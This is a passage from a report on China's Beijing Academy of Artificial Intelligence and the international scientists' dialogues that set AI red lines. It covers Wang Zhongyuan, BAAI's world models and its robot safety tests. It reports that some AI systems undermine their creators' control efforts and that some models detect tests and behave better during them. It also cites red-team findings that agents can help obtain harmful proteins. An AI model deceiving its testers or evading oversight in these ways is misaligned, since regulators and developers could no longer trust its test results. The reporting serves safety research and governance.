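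On 24 March Zhang spoke at the China Development Forum, where Chinese officials meet foreign experts and business leaders. He raised the possibility of a global catastrophe and called on governments and scientists to work together to keep AI from crossing red lines. The newsletter described his remarks that month as probably his strongest public statements on AI safety. He was also excited about what AI could do. According to the China Development Research Foundation's record of the session, *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), he described a robot that could work out which toy in a pile was an extinct animal and pick up the dinosaur. He expected models that handle images as well as text to give robots a brain.

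The best defence of the statement is that it showed agreement that governments could build on. The newsletter made this argument, suggesting that governments might use the statement to agree on their own red lines and then develop tests and standards for them. The vague wording helped, because people who would never have agreed on a number could agree on "substantially", and specialists could work out the number later.

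The signatories cited the Cold War cooperation between scientists and governments to avoid a nuclear catastrophe. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* draws a similar comparison with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons. The precedent is encouraging because informal talks came before treaties. But arms-control inspectors could count missiles, and instruments could detect a large nuclear test from another country. An AI model's abilities are much harder to observe from outside, so two rival governments would find it harder to trust an agreement about them.

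Governments have not built much on the statement so far. Zhang Ya-Qin said after a later dialogue that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference for policy, but he was a convener and gave no example. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This is a red line between the two governments that matter most, but it isn't one of the five from Beijing.

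China and the United States launched a dialogue on AI in May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. But at one of that summer's international meetings, the American representative emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. In the consultations beforehand, most groups had ranked safety first, but governments had ranked capacity-building above it, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports. The experts in eWeek's article wanted global red lines by the end of 2026. That December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* described global guardrails against loss of control as still to be secured, and argued that securing them would require both the United States and China.

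### Venice, Shanghai and London

The scientists have met three more times since Beijing. BAAI's leaders signed the next statement, but apparently not the one after it.

| Dialogue | Main subject of the statement | Signatories from BAAI |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and governance | Zhang Hongjiang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Zhang Hongjiang |
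| Venice, September 2024 | Enforcing the red lines | Wang Zhongyuan, Zhang Hongjiang |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and human control | None |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | None named in Tsinghua's accounts |

The scientists tried to fill some of the gaps in the Beijing proposals when they met in Venice. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a system in which each country's safety authority would require a "high-confidence safety case" before a developer released a model above a certain capability. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use. Independent auditors would check the developers' assurances, and monitoring would continue after release. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the signatories still wanted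 developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing.

They also proposed that national authorities agree in advance on how to report incidents, which warning signs should trigger action, and what to do in an emergency. To address distrust between governments, they called for research into ways for states to verify claims about AI safety. Futurism complained that they were relatively vague about the risks and how these might arise. That is a fair criticism of the Venice statement read alone, but the Beijing statement had already named specific dangers.

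Wang signed in Venice, so his support for the red lines went beyond the meeting his own laboratory had helped organise. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at the leading American developer Anthropic, also signed.

By July 2025 the scientists were describing deception as something existing systems did. In Shanghai they wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. They called for red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate the standards, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

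Nobody from BAAI is among the Shanghai signatories. This may be because the local partners this time were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and organisers tend to invite people they work with. People who didn't sign may still have attended and agreed. Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's director, took part in the dialogue but isn't on the list either.

The London meeting, at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, was about misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in Chinese and English. The signatories expected that within a year people with very few resources would have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a release, and to put these in a legal compact instead of relying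 on voluntary promises alone. They argued that such delays were particularly important for models that anyone can download, because nobody can reverse the release. This complicates Zhang Hongjiang's case for openness, since an open model is easier to inspect but can't be withdrawn if an inspector finds something dangerous.

Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Russell among the signatories. It mentions nobody from BAAI, but it names only a few of the signatories, so the omission is weak evidence that BAAI did not take part.

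### Whether AI systems have reached the lines

The Beijing signatories wanted tests for the red lines to be ready before there was a meaningful risk that a system would cross them. For cyberattacks, that risk already exists. According to the London statement, some systems can carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, and can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Whether they have crossed the Beijing line depends mostly on what "autonomously" means. Some systems have probably crossed it if a person may choose the target and leave the rest to the system, but the case is weaker if the system has to start the attack on its own initiative.

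On weapons, the London signatories cited controlled studies in which AI gave people "substantial" help in writing virology protocols, compared with using the internet alone. The Beijing statement had no such baseline. But a protocol is only part of making a weapon, and mid-2025 systems could help non-experts with only some laboratory steps. Several leading developers have added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. Under the Beijing proposals, a developer has to show that its model won't cross the red line, so a developer in that position could not release the model without the restrictions and would also have to show that they work.

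The evidence on replication and power seeking is thinner. In London the scientists still described losing control of increasingly autonomous systems as a future risk. Concordia AI, which tests advanced models itself, found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI set that threshold itself, and a model can cross it without crossing any of the Beijing red lines.

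On deception, the Shanghai statement describes systems that already work against their creators' controls, though doing so in some experiments is not the same as doing it "consistently". Fattahi (2026) writes in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of a review backed by more than 30 countries, that some models have also learned to tell when someone is testing them. A model that recognises a test can behave better during it than in ordinary use. A developer could therefore present good test results on weapons or cyberattacks in good faith, and the regulator would still not know what the model would do after its release.

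## BAAI under Wang Zhongyuan

### From industry to BAAI

Wang Zhongyuan had run BAAI for about a month when he signed the Beijing red lines. He came from industry, and none of the jobs on his published record was in AI safety. He earned three computer science degrees from Renmin University in Beijing, then spent more than six years at Microsoft Research Asia. At Facebook he built a service that identifies the person, place or thing a piece of text refers to. At Meituan, a food-delivery and local-services company, he led work on a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) covering food and entertainment. In 2020 he joined the short-video company Kuaishou, where he oversaw five departments as a vice-president, according to labindex's online profile *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*.

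In a 2026 interview with 贝壳财经, the business desk of the Beijing News, Wang explained why he left (*AI浪潮录｜王仲远：功成不必在我，智源的朋友遍天下*). In 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, he taught third-graders a lesson on AI and showed them how it could write their essays and solve their maths problems. A girl asked what they would still need to learn if AI could do everything. Wang said the question struck him to the heart. He had come to think that large models might bring an industrial revolution, and he wanted to advance the technology and make sure it did good.

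Wang describes BAAI's job as research that universities can't do and companies don't want to do. In its early years, he said, it was much like OpenAI, a non-profit whose director answered to a council. OpenAI later became a commercial company, whereas BAAI hands mature projects over to new companies. Researchers who had worked on BAAI projects later founded Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and the robotics company Galbot. Wang doesn't regret losing them, because the companies bring BAAI research money and remain its partners. But the companies then make the decisions about testing and releasing the models, and BAAI can't make them keep to the red lines, though it can set an example.

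### Wang on AGI and safety

Wang used to think that AGI was 40 or 50 years away. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT persuaded him that it might take only four or five, or until 2027 or 2028 counting from 2023. By late 2026 he thought that some degree of AGI might already exist, and he called the latest models' abilities in programming, mathematics and science AGI-level. Huang had said something similar that year, after lowering his threshold for AGI. Wang instead distinguishes digital AGI, which he thinks is here or close, from AGI in the physical world, which he thinks is still a long way off.

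When the interviewer turned to safety, Wang talked about the physical world. A robot that brings an old person a glass of water has to determine whether the water is scalding and whether it will spill. He argued that people can sometimes repair digital damage, but physical harm may be impossible to undo. He said BAAI, as a non-profit, looks at these dangers earlier than companies do.

Wang is right about the scalded hand, but digital harm can also be permanent, for instance once people have downloaded a dangerous model. An AI system can also cross any of the five Beijing red lines without a body, for example by copying itself, breaking into a bank or deceiving its testers, so those rules mainly concern the kind of AGI that Wang thinks may already exist.

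At an event in November 2026, reporters asked Wang about the relationship between people and AI. He replied that people increasingly judge what models produce, make the final decisions and bear the responsibility, according to *物理AI有了新考场* (北京商报 [Beijing Business Today], 2026). His answer describes how people work with AI now, but leaves open whether they could keep that role with a system much more capable than they are.

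Wang's known record on catastrophic risk is mainly his signatures in Beijing and Venice. They show that he was willing to endorse strict rules, but not which of the arguments behind them he finds convincing. His remarks about robots don't show that he is unworried about losing control of AI, since the interviewer never asked him about it.

### From language to the physical world

BAAI's best-known scientific result under Wang is Emu3, a multimodal model that works with text, images and video. Most such models process each kind of data separately, but Emu3 learns from all of them by predicting the next token, as language models do. It can both interpret and generate pictures. *Nature* published the paper, "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models", in January 2026 according to Chinese reports, or in February according to Geopolitechs.

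BAAI had released a successor, Emu3.5, as open source in October 2025. BAAI also applied the method to neuroscience with Brainμ 1.0, a model that turns brain signals into text, images or sound and back, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026), a report on that year's conference.

Wang doesn't think language models alone will produce machines that can cope with the physical world. He wants AI to move from predicting the next word to predicting the "next physical state", meaning what will happen to objects after a given action. At the conference in June 2026 he presented Physis, a world model built for this. It compresses video, depth images, 3D scans and touch data into a single internal description of a physical situation, and predicts how that situation will change. Other parts of the system can turn the prediction into a video or a robot's movement.

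The version shown in June was still in training. In November BAAI released a preview of the next version, with nearly two billion parameters and 1.2 million hours of training data. It can control a robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), and BAAI says industrial and chip-making sites already use it, according to 东方财富网's *智源推出REAL平台，构建物理AI真实智能“标尺”* (2026), a financial news report.

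BAAI also introduced Innata-0, which pairs a world model with an agent. The model predicts events and generates movements, while the agent plans long tasks, checks whether each step worked and tries to recover when something goes wrong. BAAI trained the two together so that the agent's need to recover from mistakes shapes what the model learns.

### What robots still lack

Wang explains that people handle a cup of coffee more carefully than a capped bottle of water because they know the coffee might spill and stain the carpet. They have practised such predictions since infancy. A robot may work well at one station on a production line but fail when the task or the room changes.

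Wang gave several reasons in an interview with the China Securities Journal, printed alongside the conference report in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (郑, 2026). Data about physical interactions are scarce, researchers haven't settled on a technical approach, and existing tests are poor. A video generator can show a pig flying because its makers trained it partly on science-fiction films and never required it to obey physics. Simulators can supply some of the missing data, but people don't know enough physics to make them exact. Wang hopes that robots in everyday use will eventually produce an "internet of the physical world" that supplies such data, as the ordinary internet supplied text for language models.

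He expected world models to keep developing for at least three to five years, but acknowledged that researchers might be stuck on one problem for that long or might make a sudden breakthrough. Home robots will take longer, because they also need better batteries and must be safe in much messier surroundings.

BAAI's own tests, published in November, support much of this account. 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) describes four rankings. In one, BAAI gave 30 models 13,262 questions from existing public tests of the reasoning that robots need. The models averaged 83.8 points on scientific understanding but only 37.8 on short-term memory. In another, ten models controlled real robots in 5,000 trials across 50 tasks, and the best scored 66.56.

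Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon came first in reasoning with 75 points, while RynnBrain, a model made for robots, came 18th with 49.5. These results challenge the view that robots need specialised models. Wang responds that reasoning isn't enough. If a factory's robots depend on a model in a distant data centre, a network fault can stop the whole production line. He therefore expects robots to use several models, some general and some specialised.

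BAAI presents itself as an independent third party in these tests, but it builds models of the same kind and launched two of them at the same event. Outside laboratories should therefore repeat the tests before anyone relies on the rankings.

### Safety tests for robots and proteins

BAAI's largest recent work on safety is also about robots. Li Chaozhuo, who heads its trusted AI safety centre, argued that earlier tests mostly checked the machine itself, for example whether it bumped into things or dropped them. But a robot can make every movement correctly and still hurt someone. BAAI proposed judging robots by whether their behaviour harms people, a standard called "human-sense safety" (人感安全).

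To test this, BAAI worked with universities including Tsinghua and Peking University. A large model generated dangerous situations, and the robots' models had to reason about each one and generate a video of what they would do. One instruction was to lay a lamp's power cable across a lit candle. One robot did nothing, while the other picked up the cable, placed it on the flame with perfect technique and scored zero, according to CCTV News's *聚焦应用安全 具身智能评测体系发布* (2026). Both AI models and people score the responses. The full test, Embodied-SafeWorld, has 21,600 samples covering nine types of risk, and BAAI has used it on four representative kinds of robot model.

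This design is sensible because thousands of experiments with real flames would be unsafe, and videos show what a model would have a robot do before it controls one. The test also covers a small part of the alignment problem, because the robot has to detect when an instruction would cause harm its user may not have intended. But a real arm may slip while doing what the video shows. A robot that never did anything would also pass the candle question, so a good score is only informative if the same robot carries out harmless instructions. Neither 智东西 nor 东方财富网 gives any scores from the safety test, although 智东西 gives scores from the capability rankings.

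Embodied-SafeWorld, as these reports describe it, also tests for very different dangers from those in the Beijing statement. It is about harmful actions in everyday settings. A robot that burns down a house is a serious hazard, but its owner can normally switch it off. The test would not reveal whether a system was hiding its abilities or trying to avoid being switched off.

BAAI's work on proteins deals more directly with catastrophic risk. In June 2026 it said its red-team experiments had confirmed that AI agents can help someone identify and obtain harmful proteins. It promised a report soon and introduced an agent that simulates an attacker, so that developers can find weak points before a real attacker does. The finding bears directly on the Beijing red line about weapons, but the announcement included no baseline for judging whether an agent crosses it.

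At the same conference BAAI launched AREX, an agent for scientific research that reviews the literature, designs studies, explores experiments and writes up results. An agent that does this work well could also help someone with bad intentions. BAAI is well placed to study this danger because it can test its own products, and it has a particular duty to do so.

### Two outside judgements

Singer and colleagues count BAAI among three Chinese institutions that have done "substantial work on AI safety evaluations". The others are the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. Their tests range from checking for outputs that the government thinks damage China's image to checking whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of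 the work are sometimes unclear.

Logogram is harsher, arguing that Huang's call for stronger defences doesn't seem to match how BAAI spends its resources. The essay describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as one of the most active organisations in Chinese safety research and credits it with much of the country's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because a laboratory can run many tests of existing models without doing much research into how to make models safe. Singer and colleagues also assess the three institutions together, so their praise doesn't show how much of the work was BAAI's. Logogram's comparison of BAAI with Shanghai is more useful, because both are state-backed laboratories that build large models. It suggests BAAI could have done more under much the same political conditions.

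The Carnegie paper appeared in June 2025, before BAAI announced its protein and robot tests. The tests strengthen the case that BAAI does substantial evaluation work. They do less to answer Logogram's criticism, because it is easier to find that a robot will set fire to a cable than to train one that reliably won't.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that includes BAAI, presented itself in Paris in February 2025. It mainly represents China in international discussions and also advises the government. Unlike the British and American AI safety institutes, it doesn't test advanced models itself. Its members can test them but remain independent of the network. CnAISDA places no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers.

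The arrangement suits the government, which can send a group of respected experts abroad without choosing one institution as the national authority. According to Singer and colleagues, the network's leaders credibly claim official support, though its exact relationship with the government is unclear. One surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has little background in AI safety. It may be there to provide administrative help or to represent industry.

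Membership gives BAAI a place in these discussions but not a leading one. The network's phone number and address are at Tsinghua University, and Singer and colleagues single out Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi as important in building the network. None of the four works at BAAI, although Zeng led the drafting of the principles it released in 2019. Zeng also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which acts as a safety institute for the city. The existence of this separate body may be one reason why BAAI has concentrated on building models.

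### The American export restrictions

In March 2025, a month after the Paris launch, the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, saying it was developing large AI models and computing chips for defence. BAAI objected to the listing. Suppliers now need a licence to send it goods, software or technology covered by American export rules, including advanced chips.

The restrictions make FlagOS, another BAAI project, more valuable. The software, which BAAI develops with the open-source community, lets AI models run on chips from different manufacturers. By June 2026 it supported 32 chips from 18 companies, so a laboratory that can't buy the chip it wants can more easily move its models to another.

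BAAI remained in contact with American scientists after the listing. Two American Turing Award winners, Whitfield Diffie and Andrew Barto, talked about safety at its conference in June 2026. Diffie argued that developers should specify exactly what a program must do and then prove mathematically that it does it. Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, warned that a badly designed reward can lead a system to satisfy its instructions in a perverse way.

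Nobody from BAAI signed the statement from the Shanghai dialogue, which took place four months after the listing, but the dates alone don't establish a connection. The restrictions could do more damage to joint technical work, because American researchers may have to check whether they need a licence to share unpublished software or technical data with BAAI. Tests for dangerous capabilities often involve such material, which researchers can't simply publish.
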